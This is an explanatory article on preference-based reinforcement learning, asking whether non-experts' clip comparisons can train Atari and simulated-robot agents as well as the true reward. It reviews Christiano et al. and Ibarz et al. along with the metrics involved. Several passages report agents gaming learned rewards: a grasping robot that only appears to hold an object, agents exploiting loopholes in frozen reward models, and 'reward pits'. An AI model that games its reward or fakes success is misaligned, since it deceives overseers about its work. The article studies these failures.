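# Can non-experts' preference labels train policies as good as those trained on the true reward?

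## The question and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and a reward function returns a number after each action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the total of these numbers. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and a function that only roughly matches the intended task will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

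Alternatively, a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such picks to score behaviour, and the agent trains on those scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011 as preference-based reinforcement learning. The newer name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also covers other kinds of feedback, but many papers use the two terms interchangeably.

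Picking the better of two clips takes less skill than programming a reward or demonstrating the task, so people with no special training can do it. It is harder to tell whether their choices are good enough to train a policy, because a task without a reward function has no score for measuring the result. Researchers therefore use tasks with a known reward, such as an Atari game with its own score. They hide this true reward from the agent, train it on people's choices, and then use the hidden reward to score the finished policy. They compare the policy's score with that of a second agent trained directly on the true reward.

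### The training loop

In the system of Christiano and colleagues three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves it. The rewards come from the reward model, the network that scores behaviour.
2. The system cuts segments of one to two seconds out of the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. Each pair is a preference query.
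3. The reward model retrains on all the answers so far, and its new scores go back to the policy.

The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie, or "can't tell". The system stores a preference for one clip as a pair of weights, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a tie as (0.5, 0.5). It discards "can't tell" answers.

Having a person reward the agent directly, without a reward model, would be simpler but would take too much of the person's time, because an agent of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, Christiano and colleagues needed human answers on less than 1% of what the agent did, and the model scored the rest. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that researchers can also test the reward model by itself, before any policy depends on it.

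The process repeats because the policy's behaviour changes during training. Early on, a simulated walker flails on the ground, and answers about flailing give little information about which of two gaits is better. New queries train the reward model on the policy's current behaviour. Some experiments instead fit the reward model once, to a fixed set of recorded behaviour.

### From choices to scores

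The reward model has no rewards to learn from, only choices, so its designers need an assumption that connects the two. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the learned return of segment A, which is the sum of the reward model's scores over that segment. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is then

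P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose the learned returns are 3 and 2. The formula gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 0.73, so the model predicts that about three people in four would choose A. Returns of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. Similarly, in chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings determines the estimated chance that one beats the other, whatever their level.

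Fitting the model means adjusting its scores until its predictions match the recorded answers as well as they can. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. If w(A) and w(B) are the stored weights for a query, the loss on that query is

loss = − w(A) · ln P(A over B) − w(B) · ln P(B over A)

and training minimises the total over all queries. In the example, an answer of A costs 0.31 and an answer of B costs 1.31, so an answer that contradicts the prediction pushes the scores harder. A tie costs 0.81, and the cost would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the two returns were equal. Ties therefore pull the scores of two segments together, which is why the system keeps them and discards only "can't tell".

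The formula assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and propose that people respond to regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones.

Bradley-Terry also implies that people almost never make mistakes when the difference in returns is large enough. With learned returns of 12 and 2, it predicts a choice of A with probability 0.99995. Real people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. Half of the random answers between two clips are right by chance, so this amounts to about 5% wrong labels. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, make the correction by replacing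 P with 0.9P + 0.05. The 0.73 of the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71, and every prediction stays between 0.05 and 0.95. For the pair with returns of 12 and 2, a wrong answer gives a loss of 10.0 under the plain formula and 3.0 under the corrected one, so a single mistake distorts the learned scores much less.

### Oracle labels

The loop can also run without people. A short program adds up the ground-truth reward in each of the two segments and marks the one with the higher total as better. Its answers are called oracle labels, and the program has several names, including synthetic oracle, scripted teacher and synthetic labeller. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, defines the oracle as exactly this rule. Versions differ in small ways, such as whether equal totals produce a tie.

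Oracle labels are free and instant, so researchers can repeat an experiment as often as compute allows. Most work on preference-based methods uses them for that reason. They always show correctly which segment earned more reward, but not how much more. As Ibarz and colleagues note, comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. A policy trained on oracle labels can therefore perform worse than one trained on the true reward, even though every label is correct.

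Scripted labels also imitate human ones poorly. Lee and colleagues wrote imperfect variants to make them more realistic. One flips 10% of the labels, which produces twice as many wrong labels as assuming that 10% of answers are random. Another gives more weight to the end of a clip, and others declare ties or skip a query when neither segment is any good. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports a method whose results dropped markedly when scripted labels replaced human ones, and concludes that the two are not interchangeable.

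### Four measurements

An experiment with human labels can report four quantities, which are easy to mistake for one another.

One way to measure this is to train one policy on non-experts' preference labels and another on the true reward, then score both on the true reward. The gap between their scores shows how much is lost by relying on non-experts' judgment, but it also includes losses that have nothing to do with the people.

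**Human labels against oracle labels.** Both policies learn from preference queries, ideally with the same algorithm and the same number of answers, so that only the source of the answers differs. This comparison can make the method look better than it is. If a policy scores 1,000 when trained on the true reward, 500 with oracle labels and 490 with human labels, the human-label policy reaches 98% of the oracle-label policy's score but only 49% of the true-reward policy's.

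**Label match.** This is the share of queries on which the human label equals the oracle label. No policy enters into it.

**Inter-annotator agreement** measures how often different people give the same answer to the same query. It doesn't require a ground-truth reward, so it is the only one of the four measures that can be used on tasks whose reward nobody can write down. However, it cannot detect shared errors. If fifty people all choose the clip with the lower return, agreement on that query is perfect but label match is zero.

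*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) measured all four in one set of experiments and found that they do not rise and fall together. In particular, human and oracle labels could produce similar policies without a high label match.

One reason is that label match counts every query equally. In the racing game Enduro, the score rises continuously with the car's speed, so two clips that look the same can differ by a point. If the oracle picks one and a sensible person calls a tie, that counts as a mismatch. Ibarz and colleagues found that even a reward model trained on oracle labels failed to separate many such pairs, but the agent still learned to play well because the model's scores captured events that matter, such as crashes.

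### Normalized return

A return of 800 means one thing in one game and something else in another. To compare across tasks, Lee and colleagues divide:

normalized return = average return of the preference-trained policy / average return of the policy trained on the ground-truth reward

A value of 1 means that the policy trained on preferences earned the same return as the policy trained on the true reward. Values can exceed 1 because the policy trained on the true reward may not be optimal. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), one method reaches 1.1 on a simulated walking task with 1,000 oracle labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that learned rewards can do better because they may be better shaped, meaning that they give the agent credit for steps toward success that the true reward doesn't credit. The value can also exceed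 1 because the policy trained on the true reward performed poorly, and the ratio alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Other papers use the same or a similar name for different calculations. Metcalf and colleagues take the ratio at every step of training and average it. A policy with a ratio of 0.4 for the first 200,000 steps and 1.0 for the remaining 300,000 would score 0.76, even though it ends level with the policy trained on the true reward. Knox and colleagues subtract the return of an agent that acts at random, so that 0 means no better than chance, and they set 1 at optimal play. (Their printed formula divides by the optimal return alone, but for optimal play to score 1 in general, the random return must also be subtracted from the denominator.) Ibarz and colleagues also set 0 at random play, but their 1 is the best return that any of their own training set-ups achieved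 in that game, with no reference to a policy trained on the true reward.

These choices can change the answer. Suppose random behaviour earns 600 on some task, the preference-trained policy 800, and the policy trained on the true reward 1,000. The plain ratio of the two trained policies' scores is 0.80, but subtracting the random score from both first gives 0.50. The plain ratio stops making sense when scores can be negative, as in Pong. If the preference-trained policy scores −5 and the other −10, the ratio is 0.5 even though the preference-trained policy did better.

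### Fleiss' kappa

Raw agreement between labellers has a similar problem with its zero point, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this when a query has more than two labellers:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of labellers who gave the same answer. If five people answer a query and split four to one, they form ten pairs, of which six agree, so observed agreement is 0.60. Chance agreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all the answers match. If 33% of all answers are "left", 30% "right", 20% "tie" and 17% "can't tell", chance agreement is 0.33² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.17², or 0.27. If every query splits four to one, kappa is then (0.60 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.45.

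A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On the scale that Metcalf and colleagues use, 0.45 is moderate. Kappa also depends on the available answers, so values from experiments with different answer options are hard to compare. If the same five people could answer only "left" or "right" and used both equally often, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same four-to-one splits would give a kappa of 0.20.

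### Where a gap can come from

When a policy trained on human labels does worse than one trained on the true reward, the labellers are an obvious suspect. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes:

1. The reward model fails to fit the labels.
2. The agent fails to maximise the reward that the model has learned.
3. People mislabel: they meant one clip and marked the other, or misjudged what they saw.
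4. People want something other than what the benchmark rewards.

Only mislabelling and a difference in goals concern the labellers. Poor fitting and poor optimisation can ruin a policy even when the oracle's labels are all correct, so the oracle serves as a control. If the oracle-trained policy falls short of the one trained on the true reward, the cause is fitting or optimisation, and any further shortfall in the human-trained policy suggests a problem with the labellers. To tell mislabelling from a difference in goals, Ibarz and colleagues corrupted oracle labels at known rates and measured how far each game's score fell. Any part of the human shortfall that the errors cannot explain may reflect a difference in goals.

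The subtraction is not entirely clean, because when labelling and training alternate, the labels influence the policy and the policy determines which clips are labelled next. Metcalf and colleagues note that their human-trained and oracle-trained policies behaved differently after the first round of queries, so the people and the oracle were no longer labelling the same clips. Randomly injected errors may also do more or less harm than real ones, which presumably cluster on the pairs that are hard to judge.

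A difference between the labellers' goals and the benchmark's reward is a fault only if the benchmark is the standard. Standard versions of several simulated-robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. Viewers can't see torques in a video clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from the reward before they started. That was reasonable, and it brought their true reward closer to what a viewer can judge.

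### What "non-expert" and "near" mean

"Non-expert" in these papers means a person without training in machine learning or, usually, in the task. The researchers still defined the task for these people. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and a guide to good and bad behaviour. For the game BeamRider, they told them that shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. They also told them to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. Metcalf and colleagues drew on 2,033 anonymous participants from 46 countries, who had to be able to read English and received a description of success.

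Knox and colleagues prepared their participants the most. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, taught them the task's reward function in dollar amounts, let them practise, and then dropped the data of those who did badly on a comprehension test. The participants were lay people, but they knew the ground-truth reward fairly well before they labelled anything. All of these studies test whether non-experts can apply a goal that somebody else has explained to them. That is easier than forming a judgment about a goal that nobody has spelled out, so good results in these studies do not guarantee good results when the goal is left unexplained.

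"Near" is defined even more loosely. Christiano and colleagues aim "to do nearly as well as RL" with access to the reward, but give no number. Knox and colleagues call a policy near optimal when its normalized return exceeds 0.9 on their own scale, which runs from random to optimal play. Lee and colleagues and Metcalf and colleagues report ratios without setting a threshold. There is no agreed threshold, and scores of 0.9 from different papers are not equivalent.

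Any threshold would also have to allow for chance, since two training runs with identical settings can reach very different returns. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* reports results for PEBBLE, a widely used preference-based algorithm, on the simulated walking task with 1,000 labels. Over ten runs with oracle labels, the mean normalized return is 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.17. With some labels deliberately wrong, the mean is 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A single run with human labels that returned 0.80 would be consistent with either result.

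## Contractors teach simulated robots and Atari games

Before 2017, researchers had trained agents from human preferences only on small problems, often with hand-coded features to describe the behaviour. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used preferences to train agents on fifteen standard benchmark tasks, eight with simulated robots and seven Atari games, with neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. Their paper is still the usual starting point for the subject, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the primary reference.

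### What the contractors did

Contractors signed up for time slots and judged clips on a web page, using the four arrow keys for the four possible answers. They took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. A robot task needed 700 answers and an Atari game 5,500, so each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human work. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in one Atari run.

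Contractors were instructed to judge Hopper, a one-legged robot, first by its movement to the right, and to use the height of its centre to choose between roughly equal clips. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright came first and speed second. In the Atari games, contractors had to judge only what happened inside the clip and ignore how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached. Oracle labels are also based only on what happens inside the clip.

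The researchers also trained some policies on oracle labels and others directly on the true reward. For each robot, they trained separate policies on 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels. The reinforcement learning algorithm was trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for all the robot policies and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for all the game policies.

Christiano and colleagues also removed some clues to the goal that an agent could have used without any labels. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn something about the task without ever seeing a reward. They replaced these endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn like the rest of the reward. In the Atari games they blacked out the score, and in Enduro they also blacked out the speedometer.

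Removing the torque penalties was a different kind of change because it altered what counted as success. A policy that moved well but wasted a lot of force at the joints would not be penalized for it on the modified tasks.

### Simulated robots

With 700 labels, Christiano and colleagues trained policies that nearly matched those trained on the true reward on all eight robot tasks, although training was less stable. Human labels were usually slightly less effective than oracle labels. Depending on the task, 700 labels from contractors taught the robot about as much as 350 to 700 from the oracle. On the Ant task, however, human labels did clearly better than the oracle's.

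These judgments come from learning curves. The curves for human labels are weaker evidence because each shows a single training run, while the oracle and true-reward curves average five runs.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues used TRPO to train one of the same robots, HalfCheetah, ten times on the true reward. They changed only the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves differed so much that a standard test gave p = 0.0016, as if they had come from different algorithms. If two averages of five can differ that much because of the seed alone, a single run slightly below an average of five is very weak evidence that the labels were worse.

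The problem is worse for some robots than others. In the same experiments, the 95% confidence interval for TRPO's mean return extended about 4% either side of the mean on Hopper and Walker, but about 20% on HalfCheetah and 34% on Swimmer. The human curves for Hopper and Walker might therefore be more reliable, but learned rewards added more variance, and Hopper's curve was irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

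Detecting a small difference between two training methods takes many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in the later stages of model training, calculates from the run-to-run variance in that setting that it takes 16 runs on each side to show that a gain of 5 percentage points is real, and about 99 for a gain of 2 points. The figures would differ for simulated robots, but one run per task with human labels is far too few to tell "slightly less effective" from "equally effective". One run can show that a robot learned to walk at all, which is still a substantial result.

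Two of the eight tasks also provide no evidence about non-experts. One author labelled both Reacher, in which a robot arm has to touch a target, and Cheetah, because the group was short of time. Contractors labelled the other six. One of these is a simple pendulum, which Christiano and colleagues included because earlier research had used problems of that difficulty.

### Atari games

The games were harder, even with perfect labels. The policies trained on oracle labels compare with those trained on the true reward as follows:

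| Game | Oracle labels compared with the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | level or close, with as few as 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | close in the end, but slower to learn |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | substantial learning, but never level |
| Enduro | hard to learn with either |

In Space Invaders and Breakout, then, part of the gap was there before any person had judged a clip.

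On most games, policies trained on contractors' labels did about as well as those trained on the same number of oracle labels, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human labels gave results comparable to those from about 3,300 oracle labels, or 40% fewer. The human results again come from single runs, while the oracle results are averages of three.

The agent trained on human labels failed most clearly at Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. It never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg, who co-wrote the paper, are blunter in a 2017 DeepMind post, *Learning through human feedback*, writing that in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all". The paper's Breakout scores of 20 to 50 came from oracle labels.

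Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the general shortfall. The most obvious is that the contractors made mistakes. The paper doesn't report how often their labels matched the true reward, but a later experiment gives some idea. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Mechanical Turk workers compared videos of agents playing eight Atari games. Six workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept the most common answer and discarded ties and pairs where most workers were unsure. Even after this filtering, the labels matched the true order only 63% to 88% of the time. These workers watched whole demonstrations rather than clips of under two seconds, so the rates may not carry over to the contractors, but they make frequent errors plausible.

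The same experiment suggests that training can work despite a good deal of error in the rankings. Agents trained on the workers' rankings outscored the demonstrations in five of the eight games, compared with seven for agents trained on correct rankings.

Another possible reason is that contractors disagreed with each other. Several contractors labelled clips for the same training run, and the system pooled their answers. If one contractor cares more about shooting ships and another about staying alive, the reward model has to fit contradictory answers about similar clips, even if both judge carefully.

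The last reason is that contractors worked in bursts. The system was supposed to collect 500 comparisons from an untrained policy and then request more at a falling rate, so that labels would cover every stage of learning. A burst instead produces many labels about what the agent is doing that hour and few about what it does later. The Atari system also trained its reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so a long burst could erase much of what the model had learned from earlier behaviour. This is a problem with the timing of the labels rather than the contractors' judgment, and better scheduling could fix it.

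Christiano and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately, and they left all three out of the NIPS conference version of the paper. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the shortfall came from lay people judging badly rather than from the way the work was organised.

### When human labels do better than the true reward

On Ant, policies trained on human labels beat those trained on oracle labels, and on Enduro they beat the policy trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute both results to reward shaping, which is extra credit for progress towards a goal.

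Suppose overtaking a car takes five correct moves, and only the last one earns a point. An agent that starts with random moves will rarely make five correct ones in a row, so it gets almost no information about what to do. A shaped reward might give 0.2 points for each move that brings the agent closer to overtaking and subtract 0.2 for each move back. Overtaking still earns 1 point in total, but the first correct move now earns 0.2.

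This example follows a rule that Ng and colleagues published in 1999. Each state gets a number called its potential, written φ, and the shaped reward for a move is

shaped reward = true reward + φ(next state) − φ(current state)

Here the potential is 0.2 times the number of correct moves made so far, and it resets to 0 after the agent overtakes. The fifth move earns 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2, like the other four. Moving forward and then back earns 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the agent can't collect rewards by going back and forth. Shaping of this form makes learning easier without changing which policies are best.

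People can produce something similar without meaning to. Christiano and colleagues report that their Enduro labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing cars. If neither of two clips shows an overtaking, an oracle that counts only overtakings would rate them equally, while a person may well prefer the clip in which the car is gaining on the one ahead. The instructions mentioned only passing other cars and being passed, so the contractors seem to have added this preference themselves. This is the paper's best evidence that lay judgment can contribute something the benchmark's reward lacks.

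Ant is weaker evidence for that because the researchers had told the contractors to put standing upright first, and the contractors did so correctly. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus turned out to be less useful than the instruction. The oracle followed the true reward rather than the instruction, so the comparison was partly between two definitions of the task.

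The Enduro result also depends on a very weak baseline. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained algorithms on the game's true reward for 40 million frames. A well-tuned A2C, the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for their Atari games, scored 0.0, while PPO, the new algorithm Schulman and colleagues proposed, scored 758.3. If the baseline in the human-label experiment did about as badly, the agent only had to learn something to beat it, and normalizing the return would mean dividing by a number close to zero. DQN, an older algorithm that learns from the true reward, is a more informative comparison, because Christiano and colleagues describe their Enduro results as comparable to DQN's.

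OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), explains such results by saying that people sometimes shape the reward better than whoever wrote it. For Enduro, "better" means easier to learn from. The true reward describes the goal well, and PPO could learn from it. A2C apparently couldn't reach the first few points using the true reward, and the contractors' labels rewarded progress toward them.

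Reward shaping may not require human labels. With 1,400 oracle labels, which are generated from the true reward, the robots did slightly better on average than with the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward model gives positive scores to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), one reviewer found this unconvincing, reasoning that oracle labels should do strictly worse because they contain less information than the rewards they come from.

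In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues add that the difference might come from the relative scale of the rewards or from entropy regularization, a small bonus for varied behaviour that keeps an agent exploring. They added this bonus when the robots learned from a reward model, so extra exploration could explain some of the apparent advantage of learned rewards.

A programmer named Rahtz, who rebuilt the system and published the code as *learning from human preferences*, found a little independent support for shaping. In Pong, after training on oracle labels alone, the reward model seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game gives points only when a player misses. Rahtz noticed this on a graph and didn't measure it.

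Another of the conference's reviewers suspected that people respond to something like value, meaning how promising a situation is, and that this produces a shaping reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, later worked out a closely related idea. They assume that people judge clips by regret, while the reward model assumes that people add up rewards. In that case the model learns the optimal advantage of each action, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. When each action has a certain outcome, it equals

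true reward + V(next state) − V(current state)

where V is the return that the best policy can still earn from a state. This is the shaping formula with V as the potential, a choice that Ng and colleagues had singled out as especially helpful. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent can act perfectly by looking one step ahead.

If the learned advantage is exact, the best policies stay the same. But a real reward model makes errors, so a loop of behaviour that returns to its starting point may earn a positive total reward. The agent would then be rewarded for repeating the loop. Knox and colleagues used a program to generate the preferences for these experiments. Their result explains how human labels could have a shaping effect, but it doesn't establish that this happened on Ant or Enduro. People can also shape a reward in ways that mislead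 the agent, so shaping doesn't guarantee a better policy.

### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of their system at a time. They used oracle labels in every test, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per game, so human error can't explain any failures.

Removing some parts of the system made little difference or even improved results. The full system trained three reward models and asked about the clips on which their predictions differed most, but on some tasks, choosing clips at random worked better. Clip length mattered more. In the robot experiments, the system would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames as with clips.

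Another test replaced comparisons with exact scores and trained the reward model to predict each segment's true total. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though a score contains more information than a choice. This was probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. In the games, neither was consistently better. The researchers had also found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than scores, which was a practical reason to prefer comparisons for human labellers.

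The most striking failure came when the system collected all its labels at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Because the labels covered only the agent's poor early play, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. Leike and colleagues describe the same behaviour when feedback stops early, and explain that the reward model can then overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations. The agent learns to seek out those situations because it is trained to maximise the predicted reward.

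A reward model can fail when a planner optimises against it, even if nearly all the labels it learned from are correct. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), one of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips in which a simulated robot arm tries to open a drawer. Where the labellers preferred one clip, the human labels matched the true ranking on 97.6% of pairs. A planner then generated possible movements and favoured those with high learned scores. The drawer opened in all 20 runs when the planner favoured high scores gently, but in none of 20 when it favoured them strongly, because the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. Favouring high scores more strongly helped on another task, opening a window. Still, the drawer result shows that testing labels on recorded clips can miss errors that appear only when something optimises against the reward model.

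Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to keep labelling while the policy trains. Contractors must therefore be available for the whole run and label at roughly the planned pace, which proved difficult in the Atari experiments.

### Behaviours with no reward function

The paper's best-known result is a backflip. The simulated Hopper robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 preference labels, which took less than an hour to collect, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 labels. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 labels to stay level with other cars for much of an episode, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

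The authors gave all the feedback for the backflip themselves, although the DeepMind post says a non-expert can teach backflips with as little as 30 minutes of feedback. The contractors' experiments make this plausible, since a backflip is easy to recognise, but the paper doesn't test it. There was also no true reward to score the backflip against. In its announcement, OpenAI compares it with one trained on a reward function that took the researchers two hours to write, and calls the one trained from feedback far more elegant, which readers can judge only by watching the videos.

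Rahtz reproduced the Enduro behaviour with human labels in about two and a half hours, so the result didn't depend on the original group's code or labellers. Getting such a system to work reliably was harder. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz describes returning to a much simpler task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and repeating a run that had worked. Only one of three new runs with the same settings succeeded.

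When a task has no known reward, the labeller's view of the behaviour is also the only check on it. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. People judged what they saw correctly, but the camera angle hid whether the hand was touching anything. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

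## Contractors' labels in nine Atari games, and the cost of labelling errors

In the 2017 Atari experiment, agents trained on contractors' labels often did slightly worse than those trained on oracle labels, and nobody tested why. Ibarz and colleagues ran a similar experiment a year later and examined the learned reward models as well as the scores. They kept six of the seven earlier games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which a player has to explore for a long time before scoring much.

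Such games are hard for preference learning because a labeller has little basis for choosing between clips of an agent wandering aimlessly. The researchers therefore first trained the agent to imitate three to nine episodes of each game recorded by an expert game tester, and then trained it on the reward model. Without these demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even with oracle labels.

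The agents trained on human labels therefore learned from both an expert's demonstrations and non-experts' labels. The agents trained on oracle labels used the same demonstrations, so the comparison between the two kinds of label is still fair. But a good score doesn't show that non-experts' labels would have been enough by themselves.

The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and the rest at a falling rate over 50 million steps of play. This would take about nine hours at 750 labels an hour, the rate Ibarz and colleagues use in their estimates. The contractors followed both this schedule and one with 3,400 labels. They worked in sessions about six hours apart, and the agent went through about twelve rounds of training between sessions, whereas the oracle labelled new clips after every round. Each human result comes from one run, and each oracle result from three.

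### Where the contractors' labels did worse

Human labels beat oracle labels only in BeamRider. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The 2017 agent never got past the first level of Q*bert with human labels, but this time human labels did not fail in that game. The demonstrations probably helped, since they also improved the results with oracle labels there.

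In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and in Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one misses. The contractors prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, which is understandable because a 1.7-second clip may well end before anybody scores. But play restarts with an easy hit after a lost ball, so the agent could sometimes earn more learned reward by letting the ball go.

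The shaping rule from the previous section explains the problem. Extra credit for progress is harmless if the agent loses that credit when it loses the progress. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for hitting the ball and −0.2 for losing it. Losing a ball and hitting the next one then earns 0.8, and the agent can repeat this loop. If the reward for losing the ball were −1, the loop would earn nothing.

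In Montezuma's Revenge, a character searches a maze of rooms full of deadly traps. The score doesn't go down when the character dies, but the contractors marked deaths as bad, and the agent became passive. It had learned to avoid dying, and the easiest way to do that is to stay still. Many experts would probably have marked the deaths down too, so this failure may have come more from what the contractors had been told to judge than from their lack of training.

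Ibarz and colleagues had reason to expect people to do better than the oracle in games that need a lot of exploration, because a person can see that an agent is heading somewhere promising long before it scores. The contractors did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, but their labels created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. Like the credit for hitting the ball, these labels shaped the reward in a way that led the agent away from the goal.

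More labelling doesn't fix such problems unless the labeller recognises the behaviour as bad. In another test, the researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and their learned reward rose while their true score collapsed. The researchers saw no lasting exploitation of this kind when labelling continued during training, because labellers saw clips of the bad behaviour in comparisons and rated them low. But a contractor who dislikes deaths will presumably go on preferring a passive agent that stays alive.

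### Plotting learned reward against true reward

To check how well the reward model had learned the true reward, Ibarz and colleagues divided trained agents' play into segments and plotted each segment's learned reward against its true reward. If the model matched the game perfectly, all the points would fall on a straight line. The line's slope and height don't matter, because preferences don't determine the scale or zero point of the learned reward. The researchers made one plot for segments of 25 steps, the length of a labelled clip, and another for segments of 1,000 steps, a little over a minute of play.

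In Enduro, the reward models trained on contractors' labels and on oracle labels both had a nearly linear relationship with the game's score, especially over longer stretches of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model trained on oracle labels matched the score, but the one trained on contractors' labels did not. The models trained on contractors' labels also matched the score poorly in Breakout and Pong.

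In Q*bert, the contractors' reward model missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while the oracle's model captured them. Over 1,000 steps, both models matched the true reward well. An agent covers many tiles in a minute, so small overestimates and underestimates probably cancel out. The pattern was similar in Hero. People can therefore judge single clips too coarsely and still teach a useful reward, as long as their errors aren't all in the same direction.

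The plots somewhat favour the oracle, because the researchers chose its best run out of three for each game but had only one run with human labels.

### What is lost even with perfect labels

The researchers also compared their oracle-trained agents with agents that had the same demonstrations and learned from the game's true reward. No human labels entered into this comparison:

| Game | Score with oracle labels | Score with true reward |
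|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Oracle labels did better than the true reward in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games. In Hero they reached a third of the true-reward score, and in Breakout just over a quarter. A large part of the gap in these games therefore has nothing to do with people. (The oracle-label agents in the table also had some extra labels, which the system made automatically by preferring the expert's clips to the agent's.)

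Ibarz and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven. The agents in the right-hand column received a reward at every step, while the 6,800 queries covered at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the agent's experience. They argue that a fair test of the method would show the other agent the true reward on only 1% of its steps, and that agent would do very badly. This is a good defence of preference learning as a way to use scarce feedback, but in most of these games a few thousand labels could not replace a reward function.

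Seaquest has a more specific explanation. The player's submarine has to surface regularly, but the researchers had replaced the breaks between episodes with a small penalty. The agent could earn more by staying down and shooting until the game ended than by coming up, so it never learned to surface.

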